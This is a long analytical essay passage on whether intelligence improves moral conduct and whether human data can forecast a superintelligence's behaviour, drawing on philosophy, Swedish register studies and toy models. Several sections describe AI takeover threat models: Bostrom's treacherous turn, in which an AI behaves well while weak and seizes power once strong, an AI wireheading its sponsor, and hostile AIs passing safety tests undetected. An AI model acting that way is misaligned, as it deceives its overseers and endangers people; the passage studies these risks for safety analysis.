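Several writers have proposed theories of why intelligence improves conduct, which could support forecasts beyond the range of the human data. Some base their theories on history or child development. Others rely on claims about reason that would apply to any mind, so the narrow range of human intelligence is no obstacle to their arguments.

### Education and moral progress

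In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. If real minds' goals had little to do with their intelligence, he argues, education would make people better at getting what they want without improving what they want. So it would be good to educate people who share your values and safer to keep everyone else ignorant. Aaronson thinks history contradicts this, because in his account education widened people's empathy and led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

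He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, the standard example, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks somebody normally has to work to separate intelligence and goals that much. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in contrast to the orthogonality thesis, because "orthogonal" means at right angles.

His test case is the Second World War. He says that most academics who became Nazis were second-rate, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, and that the Allies won partly because the more moral side attracted cleverer people.

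The war is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list of Allied talent were Jewish or had a Jewish parent, and the Nazis began driving Jews out of German universities in 1933. People don't need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that persecutes them. A fairer test would be whether, among people the regime didn't threaten, the cleverer ones were more likely to oppose it. Aaronson's verdict on the Nazi academics is a step towards that, but he doesn't count cases.

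Moral progress over centuries is weak evidence that morality rises with intelligence. People in 1700 had much the same brains as people today, so greater inborn ability can't explain the end of slavery. Knowledge, argument and political struggle are more likely explanations. A machine could acquire all the knowledge, so moral progress may still support Aaronson's argument, but not as a trend in intelligence. The results of Sweden's school reform suggest that schooling doesn't reliably improve morals either. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) quotes Aaronson's argument with approval. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that essay was surprised that academics believe college makes students more ethical, and called it a hypothesis worth testing.

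A defender of the thesis can accept that education improves people without conceding anything. Education may only bring out concerns that people already have, and Aaronson's history contains no minds that started without any. He knows that he is extrapolating from a human pattern, and he expects Yudkowsky to call the gap between the mathematician Évariste Galois and a school bully microscopic compared with the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. He also doesn't think people are near the limit of intelligence. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that mundane constraints, such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal, have held the human brain back. His evidence therefore comes from minds far less intelligent than the ones he wants to reassure people about.

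Apart from his arguments from history, he doubts that powerful AIs will pursue one fixed goal, because it's already unclear whether ChatGPT's goal is to be helpful, to predict the next token, both or neither. He thinks an AI whose goals included pursuing and applying wisdom wouldn't turn people into paperclips. That may be right, but the AI's good conduct would then depend on that goal, which intelligence alone might not give it.

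### Learning about the world and learning ethics

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes how learning itself might shape goals. A baby needs to predict the people around it, so it builds models of what they want and believe. The models are more accurate when they represent other people's concerns as those people have them, instead of projecting the baby's own. So in learning to predict people accurately, a child gains a view of their interests that isn't centred on itself, which ethics also requires.

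Learning also depends on trust, because a baby that refused to rely on anyone without proof of their reliability would never get the experiences that could provide it. Railton concludes that a disposition to cooperate is part of the human capacity for learning. Toddlers in their second year help strangers finish tasks without any reward, and three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist rules they see as harmful or unfair. A two-year-old working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, but children spontaneously work together and share the results. Railton traces much of humanity's later advantage to this cooperation.

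He hypothesizes a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations. If he is right, removing a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity would damage the rest of its intelligence, and the mild human trend would reflect a much deeper link.

Railton's evidence comes almost entirely from humans, and some of it is weak. He points out that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, but Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found that psychopathy is almost unrelated to intelligence. Railton grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. He replies that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is easier than building one, and that no known human community consists mostly of people who play trust games selfishly.

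That answer is about communities of people who need one another. A machine that could do the work of a research institute alone or with copies of itself might not need to trust or help any human. Railton also mentions that children come to favour people they see as part of their own group. Machines could similarly learn cooperatively among themselves and leave us out.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that arguments like Railton's confuse understanding with motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do without being motivated to do it. This is a strong reply to the claim that moral reasoning improves along with other reasoning, but a weaker one to the claim that minds need cooperative dispositions to learn. Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that certain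 goals are a precondition for learning certain abilities. He doesn't think Railton attempts this, but the account of how babies learn comes close to showing it for humans.

Dung also draws evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward and can make it excellent at pursuing almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing programs have gone round in circles indefinitely because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of difficult real-world tasks whatever its reward. If it couldn't, Railton's hypothesis might be partly right. Human data can't settle this, because the studies include no one who learned without depending on other people.

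Even a very good moral learner might learn the wrong morality. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that people's moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but argues that philosophers still need a separate reason to trust those intuitions before relying on them.

### Reasoning towards moral truth

The philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on can't choose in advance where it will take them. To justify their conduct to others in their group, people must give reasons that the others can accept, and "it benefits me" isn't one, so they appeal to everyone's interests. A consistent reasoner then notices that the boundary of the group is as arbitrary as the boundary of the self, and extends moral concern to strangers and animals. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) groups Singer with the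 philosopher Derek Parfit as people who hope that moral insight might come from skill at finding means to ends. It places Bostrom on the other side with David Hume, who thought that this skill was compatible with any goal.

If Singer is right, a better reasoner should reach a more impartial morality, whether or not clever people give more to charity. But his account begins with people who had to justify themselves to others because they depended on their group. A mind powerful enough to ignore everyone's objections might never start reasoning this way, or might produce moral justifications only to persuade us.

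Bentham's Bulldog relies on rational insight instead of social pressure, and borrows an example from Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will happen on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The blogger thinks that anyone fully rational would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and would stop being indifferent. In the same way, the blogger argues, a mind vastly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. An AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and other truths that nobody can observe, so it would be odd if it missed only the moral ones.

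This argument doesn't rely on the human correlation. When critics mention clever psychopaths, Bentham's Bulldog replies that clever people also disagree about what consciousness is, and that this doesn't show a superintelligence couldn't settle the question. The blogger is cautious about the conclusion, giving the orthogonality thesis about even odds of being true and putting the chance that AI ends humanity at 8%.

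A commenter on the essay disputes that intelligence would lead a mind to moral truth. The commenter says reasoning makes a person's beliefs more consistent, but there may be many fully consistent sets of beliefs, and nothing marks the true one. Where a reasoner ends up depends on where it started, so a mind that started out valuing paperclips could become perfectly consistent and still value them. The man who ignores Tuesdays may be crazy without making any error that intelligence would correct. The comparison with mathematics also fails, on this view, because a false mathematical belief eventually leads to contradictions, while a repugnant moral belief might not. Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths. Test scores have no bearing on this disagreement about what reasoning can do.

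### From moral truth to moral motivation

Suppose that a superintelligence did find the moral truth. It would still need a reason to care. The mathematician Olle Häggström has worked out what else would have to hold for it to behave well. Dung reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths. This is moral realism.
2. Minds can know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
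3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

When Häggström raised the idea in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), he guessed that it was probably false but not implausible enough to rule out. His *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines moral realism among other problems for the standard theory of AI goals, and its abstract calls the criticisms "far from conclusive". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and describes himself as sceptical. His version of the third condition is stronger than Dung's because it requires that knowing the moral truth compels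 an agent to act on it. Motivation alone would not be enough, since someone can be motivated to keep a promise and still break it because another motive is stronger.

The first and third premises are respectable positions in philosophy. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the status of moral claims) accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

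His main objection is that the argument misreads internalism, on which a judgment that doesn't motivate isn't a moral judgment. An internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no pull to follow any of it, but would deny that the professor's statements are sincere moral judgments. Likewise, internalism allows for a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't really judge killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

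This objection is convincing. Premise 3 determines how to classify a mind that talks about ethics without acting on it, but not how often such minds occur. Strengthening premise 2 so that a superintelligence must make genuine moral judgments, including whatever motivation they involve, would assume what the argument is supposed to prove. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgments motivate those who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, which a superintelligence may not meet.

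There is also a positive reason to expect a bad goal to survive reflection. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. Until it switches, its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Dung's human parallel is a person who wants their football team to win. Losing that desire would be bad for the goal, since the person might join the other side.

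Häggström uses the same reasoning but admits that it is slightly circular. It assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal unrelated to morality, and that assumption would be false if his three conditions held. So the reasoning describes what would happen if the optimist were wrong, but doesn't show that the optimist is wrong.

Even if the three conditions held, people might not be safe. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so it would kill everyone while behaving perfectly by the true standard. Its conduct would be terrible by the measures the human studies use, which are charity, voting and crime.

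### Why a steepening curve can look weak among people

Optimists who rely on reason alone often say that a "sufficiently" intelligent mind would find the moral truth. If that means a mind far more intelligent than any human, intelligence could have almost no effect on conduct among people and still transform it at the top of the scale. This could happen if finding the moral truth required a long argument. Suppose the argument has 50 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An average person has an even chance of getting each step right, and each extra SD of intelligence doubles the odds. The table covers this argument and one with 500 steps.

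| Intelligence in SDs | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 50 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | practically zero |
| +2 | 80% | 1 in 70,000 | practically zero |
| +3 | 89% | 1 in 360 | practically zero |
| +5 | 97% | 21% | 1 in 5 million |
| +10 | 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| +20 | 99.9999% | 99.995% | 99.95% |

About 1 person in 50,000 would complete the argument's 50 steps, or roughly 24 of the 1.2 million men in the Swedish registers. Even if completing them improved conduct by 3 SDs, this would add only about 0.0002 to the correlation between intelligence and conduct, and researchers would need about 200 million people to have a good chance of detecting it. The survey by Erceg and colleagues would almost certainly include nobody who had completed the argument, so its near-zero correlations are consistent both with intelligence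 never improving conduct and with intelligence improving it enormously beyond +5.

The 50-step version fits poorly with other human evidence. If 1 person in 50,000 could complete the argument, about 160,000 people alive today could, and we would expect some of them to have published it and convinced the rest of us. But moral philosophers still disagree about nearly everything, so an optimist needs either an argument that people can't follow even when somebody explains it, or one too long for anyone to have found. The 500-step version meets the second condition, because we would expect nobody alive to complete it.

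A small human correlation is also weak evidence against Railton, for a different reason. Nearly everyone learned to speak and reason among people who looked after them. If learning and cooperation are fundamentally linked, the link is present in almost everybody, so it can't explain many of the differences between people. Similarly, oxygen is essential to health, but the amount in the air explains almost none of the health differences among people in one city. Aaronson, by contrast, claims that better-educated people have on average had better goals, so evidence that they haven't would count directly against him.

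Human data can't refute this argument, but they can't support it either. The table gives only the chance of reaching a conclusion, and the studies of people would look the same if there were no moral truth at the end of the argument, or if minds that reached it carried on as before. The location of the steep part is also a guess. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that intelligence might lead to morality "in the limit", while an AI just capable of disempowering humanity could still be very far from that limit. In the 500-step example, a machine at +7 would probably be cleverer than anyone alive but would have only about a 2% chance of completing the argument.

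## How the trend could flatten or reverse

The Swedish trends must flatten at some point, because each measures the share of people who did something, and no share can exceed 100%. Some optimists instead expect a trend that steepens beyond the human range.

### Where the Swedish lines run out

The working paper by Elinder and Erixson gives each gain both in percentage points and as a proportion of the average rate, so the average can be calculated from the two. For voting, 12.8 points is a 30% rise, so the average is 12.8 / 0.30, or about 43%. At 12.8 points per SD, the line would rise the remaining 57 points and reach 100% after about 4.5 SDs.

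| Behaviour | Average rate | Gain per SD in points | Line reaches 0% at | Line reaches 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 43% | 12.8 | −3.3 SDs | +4.5 SDs |
| Giving to charity | 17% | 7.1 | −2.4 SDs | +12 SDs |
| Eco-friendly car | 12% | 1.7 | −7.1 SDs | +52 SDs |

The steepest trend breaks down first. The line for voting implies that more than 100% of people above +4.5 SDs vote, and about 27,000 people alive today are above that level if ability follows a bell curve that far out. The line for giving, which fits the lowest Swedish band poorly, reaches zero at −2.4 SDs, inside the human range.

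A rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to start flattening well before a straight-line extrapolation reaches that limit. If each SD of intelligence multiplied the odds of voting by about 1.7, which matches the average voting rate and slope, 78% of people would vote at +3 SD, 89% at +4.5 SD and 99% at +10 SD.

The measure could reach 100% while generosity kept growing, because a man who gave $20 once in four years counts the same in the main results as one who gave away half his income. Elinder and Erixson also found similar positive links using other definitions, including the amount donated, which has no upper limit.

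### Good plateaus and ordinary ones

The ceiling on giving might also be lower than 100%. Suppose only half of all men want to give to charity, which caps giving at 50%. Suppose also that an average man who wants to give has a 32% chance of doing so, and each extra SD of intelligence doubles his odds. Then about 5% of the lowest Swedish band would give, 16% of the middle band and 33% of the top one, which is close to the real figures.

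This curve reaches 47% at +5 and levels off at 50% by +20. In this model, intelligence has by then removed every obstacle for the men who wish to give, and the other half never had that wish. An odds curve with a ceiling of 100% fits the Swedish bands about as well, so we can't tell from the bands how many men would give if nothing stopped them.

The height of a plateau therefore matters more than whether there is one. Suppose conduct improves by 0.15 SDs per SD of intelligence, as in the altruism survey, but stops improving once intelligence is 3 SDs above the human average. Minds beyond that point would be expected to behave 0.45 SDs better than the average human, which is good but ordinary. The next table compares this with a plateau where expected conduct is 3 SDs above the human average. In both cases, individual minds vary around the plateau as much as people do.

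| Conduct at the plateau | Chance of behaving worse than the average person | Chance of behaving worse than 99.9% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 SDs above average | 32% | 1 in 4,100 |
| 3 SDs above average | 0.1% | 1 in 1.6 billion |

A developer that trained 1,000 separate minds at the lower plateau would have about a 21% chance of producing at least one that behaved worse than 99.9% of people. At the higher plateau, the risk would be negligible.

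Ordinary human conduct is tolerable partly because ordinary people can't do much damage and others can usually stop them. A superintelligence that behaved the same way would not have those limits. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) quotes Montesquieu, who thought experience showed that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it". If that is even roughly true, a trend that levelled off at the ordinary human standard would not make a far more powerful mind safe. A plateau at very good conduct, though, would be almost as reassuring as a trend that never stopped.

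### Plateaus that researchers have reported

The best-known recent claim of a plateau comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which used the Swedish conscription test to study 59,000 men. According to its summary, ability and wages rise together until about €60,000 a year (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's post of the same name, 2023). Above that, average ability stays at around +1 SD, and the top 1% of earners score slightly worse than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) attributed this to luck and the social environment people are born into, and noted that the findings cover only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

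In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with similar Finnish records and found no plateau. The main sample covers 336,000 men. The Finnish and Swedish graphs look very similar up to the top tenth of earners. Beyond that, average ability in Finland rises faster and faster, and 29% of the top 1% of earners scored in the highest band of the test. In the Swedish data, the share in the highest band is flat among the top tenth and then falls steeply. Terviö could not explain the difference.

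Even if the Swedish finding is right, it is not evidence that earnings stop rising with ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how clever high earners are, whereas saturation is about how much clever people earn, and the answers can differ. Suppose every man earns €30,000 plus €5,000 for each SD of ability, except for a random 1% who earn €1 million. The top 1% of earners then have average ability, while the next 1% are on average about 2.7 SDs above the mean. Yet average earnings still rise by almost €5,000 with each SD, at every level of ability.

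The same applies to morality. If saints were no cleverer than merely decent people, that would not show that conduct levels off as intelligence rises. To show that, we would need the average conduct of people at each level of intelligence. When Terviö looked at earnings this way, average earnings rank rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly faster near the top.

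A plateau can also be an artifact of measurement. The Finnish register replaces the wages of the top 1% with that group's median, which Terviö warns could make the link between ability and earnings look weaker near the top than it is. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A yes-or-no record of charitable giving has a similar defect, as would a morality questionnaire on which many people got full marks.

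### A mind whose options change

Conduct can get worse with intelligence even if intelligence never changes anyone's values. Imagine minds that care only about their own income. Each can earn it lawfully or through crime, and chooses whichever pays better. Let *x* be a mind's ability in SDs above the human average, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

lawful work pays 1 + 0.5*x*,

crime pays 0.2*x* + 0.05*x*².

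The squared term is there because ability helps a thief in two ways that multiply: a more able thief can take more and is more likely to get away with it. The advantage of staying lawful is the difference between the two,

1 + 0.3*x* − 0.05*x*².

The advantage over crime grows until *x* = 3 and then shrinks. It reaches zero at *x* = (0.3 + √0.29) / 0.1, or about 8.4, and beyond that crime has the higher payoff.

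To turn the payoffs into a trend, suppose that minds of equal ability face different circumstances, which shift the advantage up or down with a standard deviation of 1.

| Ability in SDs | Lawful work pays | Crime pays | Advantage of lawfulness | Share of minds that stay lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 84% |
| +2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 92% |
| +3 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 93% |
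| +5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 89% |
| +8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 58% |
| +10 | 6.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 | 16% |
| +20 | 11.0 | 24.0 | −13.0 | practically none |

Suppose that all minds in a population are equally selfish, and that between −2 and +3 the more intelligent ones break the law less only because they have better jobs to lose. A researcher who studied only that range might conclude that more intelligent minds are better people. But in the same population, minds at +8 are no more law-abiding than those at −2, and nearly all minds at +20 are criminals.

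The crossing point depends heavily on the invented numbers. Lawfulness is advantageous up to about +18 if the squared term uses 0.02 instead of 0.05, but only up to +5 if it uses 0.1. Without the squared term, lawfulness is always advantageous. So the model shows that a reversal is possible without any change in values, but not that one is likely.

In this version, the trend flattens enough by +3 that a large study should detect it. But if the reward for crime were 0.2*x* + 0.0005*x*⁴ instead, the extra term would add only 0.04 at +3. The trend in lawfulness would look like a straight line among people, but lawfulness would peak at about +5.3 and stop being worthwhile at about +9.3.

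A mind's values might also change as it became smarter, and not necessarily for the better. The If Anyone Builds It page *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* distinguishes what an AI wants from what it wants to want. People who reflect on themselves sometimes become kinder because kindness is among the things they want to want. The page argues that what an AI wants to want would probably be strange too, so reflection might change its goals without making it more humane. Studies of people can't test this prediction about AIs.

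### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, tells a story in which the trend reverses. As software improves, self-driving cars have fewer accidents and military robots hit fewer bystanders. People who warn of disaster are repeatedly wrong, and the public concludes from good data that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a new, more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out and it destroys them.

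Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, then starts pursuing its own goals without warning once it is strong enough to win. The LessWrong entry *Treacherous Turn* gives the same explanation as the lawfulness model: below some level of capability, an agent gets more by trading with others, and above that level it can get more by force.

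Bostrom's story adds an AI that foresees the change. The minds in the lawfulness model take the better option at each moment, without planning. Bostrom's AI may behave well to get its makers to trust it with more power, so its good record may be part of a plan. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "adversarial" for cases like this, in which an agent with its own goals causes a measure to fail. The human trend in the Swedish registers may partly reflect self-interest, but not preparation for a takeover, since none of the people in them could expect to become a superintelligence.

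Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no initial deception. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being good company and earning money, so the sponsor is more pleased as the AI becomes more capable. Then it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal has not changed, but its greater intelligence has given it a morally worse way to achieve it.

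The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) objected that under this idea, no amount of good behaviour could rule out a treacherous turn, because a dangerous AI would behave just as well as a safe one. A hostile AI might even exist already and be hiding. The blog suggested that Bostrom would probably accept that plenty of reassuring evidence should make a turn much less likely, but found no passage in that chapter where he says so.

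How much good behaviour should reassure us depends on how well a hostile AI can hide. Suppose an AI that we thought equally likely to be hostile or safe passes 1,000 tests. If a hostile AI would slip up in 1 test in 1,000, it would have only a 37% chance of passing them all, so we should now be about 73% confident that this one is safe. If a hostile AI would never slip up, we should still be only 50% confident. These tests therefore can't detect the worst case, as the objection says, but that doesn't make the worst case probable. A better test would give the AI what looks like a chance to steal without being caught, though a very intelligent AI might notice the trap.

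### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law covers some reversals that involve no scheming. In the extremal form, one of four that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, selecting for very high values of a measure leads to conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Model insufficiency and a change in regime, the two problems that make distant forecasts fail, are both types of extremal Goodhart. The lawfulness model has elements of both. One formula describes the payoffs at every level, so fitting a straight line to them is model insufficiency. But a mind that always took the better-paid option would switch abruptly from lawful work to crime at +8.4, which would look like a change in regime.

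The usual mathematical illustration is a correlation inside a boundary. Suppose that intelligence and morality correlate at 0.15 and follow bell curves, as before, but that no mind can be more than 20 SDs from the average on the two combined. With intelligence *x* and morality *y*, both in SDs, this means

*x*² + *y*² ≤ 400.

At an intelligence of +3 SDs, the boundary allows any morality between −19.8 and +19.8, so it would not show up in a study of people. Even at +19, mean morality is +2.85 SDs, as the straight line predicts. It then drops to about +2.1 at +19.8 and +1.0 at +19.95, and at +20 the boundary allows only 0. A designer who picked a fairly intelligent mind would therefore benefit from the correlation, but picking the most intelligent mind possible would give exactly average morality.

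The result depends on the shape of the boundary. If intelligence and morality each had a separate limit of 20 SDs, the most intelligent minds would still average 3 SDs above the mean in morality. The circular boundary makes sense if both draw on the same scarce resource, such as training time, so that pushing one to its limit leaves none for the other. We don't know whether this is true of possible minds.

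Extremal cases can be counted under Goodhart's law because aiming at the measure is what takes us outside the data. Some people object that a fitted curve failing outside its data is ordinary extrapolation error, and that Goodhart's law should cover only cases where a measure and its goal diverge because someone is aiming at the measure.

The objection seems mostly right for intelligence and morality. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that causes the relationship between a proxy and an intended goal to collapse. Developers want intelligent machines because intelligence is useful, and few of them treat it as a proxy for goodness. If a machine at +20 turns out to be bad, the people who trusted the human trend will have made an extrapolation error. The term "Goodhart" would fit if a developer made a system more intelligent in order to make it more moral. The forecast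 is equally unreliable in both cases.

### Why cooperation might keep paying

The lawfulness model leaves out the effect of a theft on future income. Suppose that one theft permanently ends all lawful trade, and that a mind values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. An honest career is then worth ten times one year's lawful pay, or 10 + 5*x*, while the theft pays 0.2*x* + 0.05*x*² once. The point above which crime pays better moves from +8.4 to about +98. Repeated dealings can therefore move a reversal far beyond any ability considered here, as long as the victims can refuse to deal with a thief. If the thief is strong enough to keep stealing every year, the point returns to +8.4.

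Thompson, an economist, argues that a superintelligence would have reasons to hold back even if it cared nothing for people. In his basic model, a machine that wants zinc for paperclips can buy it or steal it. The machine does best by stealing if nobody responds, but it does better by buying than by stealing and being punished. Whenever people would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it, the machine predicts that they will punish it, so it buys the zinc.

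Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time. If they can't punish the machine but can move to a rival, it takes less from them so that they don't leave. If there is no rival, a patient machine still takes only part of what people produce, because it depends on them to produce more. Even a machine with no long-term stake in people can't steal goods they haven't made yet. They can threaten to make only enough to live on, so the machine has to pay them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the machine is short-sighted and people can't punish or escape it.

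Suppose a machine has no rivals, and people make 100 units a year if it takes nothing and one unit less for each percentage point it takes. The machine collects most by taking 50%, which gives it 25 units a year. If it values a unit next year at more than 75% of a unit this year, it prefers this to seizing 100 units once and getting nothing afterwards. People would survive with 25 units a year instead of 100, so the trend in conduct would reverse, though without a catastrophe.

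The restraint also ends if the machine no longer needs the people. If it could make 30 units a year itself from the same land and energy, it would do better without them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that machines could reach this point soon after they overtake people. Its author had doubted the economist Robin Hanson's claim that law is our best protection from superintelligent machines, but came to take it more seriously.

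The post argues that law can protect the weak when there are many powerful agents and none is stronger than the rest combined. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority, and each agent they approach might report them. If each recruit has a 5% chance of doing so, a plotter among 100 equally powerful agents needs 50 recruits and has about an 8% chance of avoiding exposure. With only three agents, the plotter needs one recruit and has a 95% chance. Agents who join a successful robbery also have to worry about being in the next minority.

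Both reasons would apply to machines without any kindness, but they have limits. An agent more powerful than everyone else combined would not need allies to form a majority. The post also warns that an obvious dividing line makes plotting easier, because everyone can guess which side the others will take and robbing one group need not lead to robbing the next. The line between humans and machines might be that obvious, so the post favors having a wide range of machines and human-machine hybrids under a single law. Hanson's own post on Overcoming Bias, *Prefer Law to Values*, says that shared law should matter more to us than shared values, but it makes this point about a period when robots are not yet vastly more capable than people.

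Legal scholars have suggested building up these incentives deliberately. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that they gain more from many small trades with people than from fighting them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, however, applies a standard model of how wars start and argues that two of the usual causes are especially likely here. People would struggle to measure an AI's abilities or understand its reasoning, so the two sides could misjudge each other. Both sides would also struggle to make promises that the other could trust. An AI at +5 might sincerely prefer trade, but if it expects to reach +10, people have little reason to believe that the preference will last.

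Large studies of people, including the Swedish registers, show no downturn. Elinder and Erixson mention only one bend in their review of earlier work, and it is a hopeful one. Across countries, carbon emissions first rise and then fall as average IQ increases, though countries differ in many other ways. This is good evidence that extra intelligence doesn't make people worse within the range studied. But everyone in these studies lived under laws, dealt repeatedly with the same people and had plenty of equally able rivals. The selfish minds in the lawfulness model would also behave well under those conditions, so the absence of a downturn among people is little evidence of how a mind that had outgrown those conditions would behave.

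## Other relationships extended beyond their data

Nobody can yet check a forecast of how a superintelligence would behave. But people have extended many other trends past their data, and in some cases we know whether the trend held.

### Height and sprinting

Taller people tend to be better at basketball, and NBA players have ranged from 1.60 m to 2.31 m in height. Extending the trend would predict that Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 m, would have been the best prospect. But he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play at all. *New paper*, a post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced Manheim and Garrabrant's work, uses him as its example of extremal Goodhart.

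Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder. American men average about 1.76 m with an SD of about 7 cm, which puts him nearly 14 SDs above average. If height followed a bell curve that far out, nobody so tall would ever have lived, so his height was a sign of an unusual cause. A machine's intelligence at +20 SDs would be too. But a trend can still hold when the cause is unusual. Gheorghe Mureșan, one of the two 2.31 m players, also had a pituitary disorder, and the league named him its most improved player in 1996.

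Extreme height also creates a mechanical problem. If a body keeps the same proportions as it gets taller, its weight rises with the cube of its height, but the cross-section of its bones rises only with the square. A man 1.55 times the average height would weigh about 3.7 times as much, on bones with only 2.4 times the cross-section. Someone who knew this could have predicted problems at extreme heights without measuring any extremely tall people.

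The sprinting forecast had no such theory behind it. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) plotted the winning times of the men's and women's Olympic 100-metre finals over about a century. More complicated curves fitted no better than straight lines, which explained 79% of the variation in one set of times and 88% in the other. The women's times were falling faster, so the extended lines crossed at the 2156 Games, where the women's winning time would be 8.079 seconds and the men's 8.098. The 95% confidence interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788.

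The statistician Kenneth Rice replied that the same analysis implied sprinters would record negative times from about 2636. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, which quotes his letter, suspects that the forecast was a joke about extrapolation. If so, the joke was useful because we can check the forecast's predictions.

| Olympic final | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
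| Men, 2008 | 9.73 s | 9.69 s | 0.04 s |
| Women, 2008 | 10.57 s | 10.78 s | 0.21 s |
| Men, 2024 | 9.55 s | 9.79 s | 0.24 s |
| Women, 2024 | 10.30 s | 10.72 s | 0.42 s |

The 2024 forecasts come from extending the published lines. Sky Sports lists the men's results, and ESPN's *Who are the world's fastest humans?* gives both winning times for 2024. In 2008, the first Olympics after the data ended, both winning times fell within the margins of error that Tatem and colleagues gave. By 2024, four Olympics later, the forecast error for the women's time was nearly twice the 2008 margin, and the straight line was clearly drifting from the results.

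Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, explains why. Progress in running records began to flatten in the 1980s, before anyone published these forecasts. The average gap between men's and women's records in Olympic running events was 10.2% in 1990 and 11.2% in 2024. Women's quick improvement in the marathon in the 1970s and early 1980s was a one-time catch-up as they gained more chances to compete and earn money. Rohrer also objects to relying on a single ten-second race every four years when researchers could have used world records from all competitions.

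Whipp and Ward made the same mistake earlier, in 1992, when they extended straight lines through marathon records and predicted that women would match men in 1998. At the end of that year, the women's record was still more than 10 minutes slower than the men's, and by 2016 the gap was over 12 minutes, according to The Conversation's *Will women ever be able to compete against men in Olympic events?*.

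The two forecasts also contradict each other. As Rohrer points out, Whipp and Ward assumed that speed rises in a straight line, while Tatem and colleagues assumed that finishing time falls in one. Speed is distance divided by time, so it can't rise in a straight line if time falls in one. If we take the 2004 forecast's fitted times for 1928, when women first ran the Olympic 100 metres, and for 2004, convert them to speeds, and extend straight lines through those speeds, the women overtake the men in about 2318 instead of 2156.

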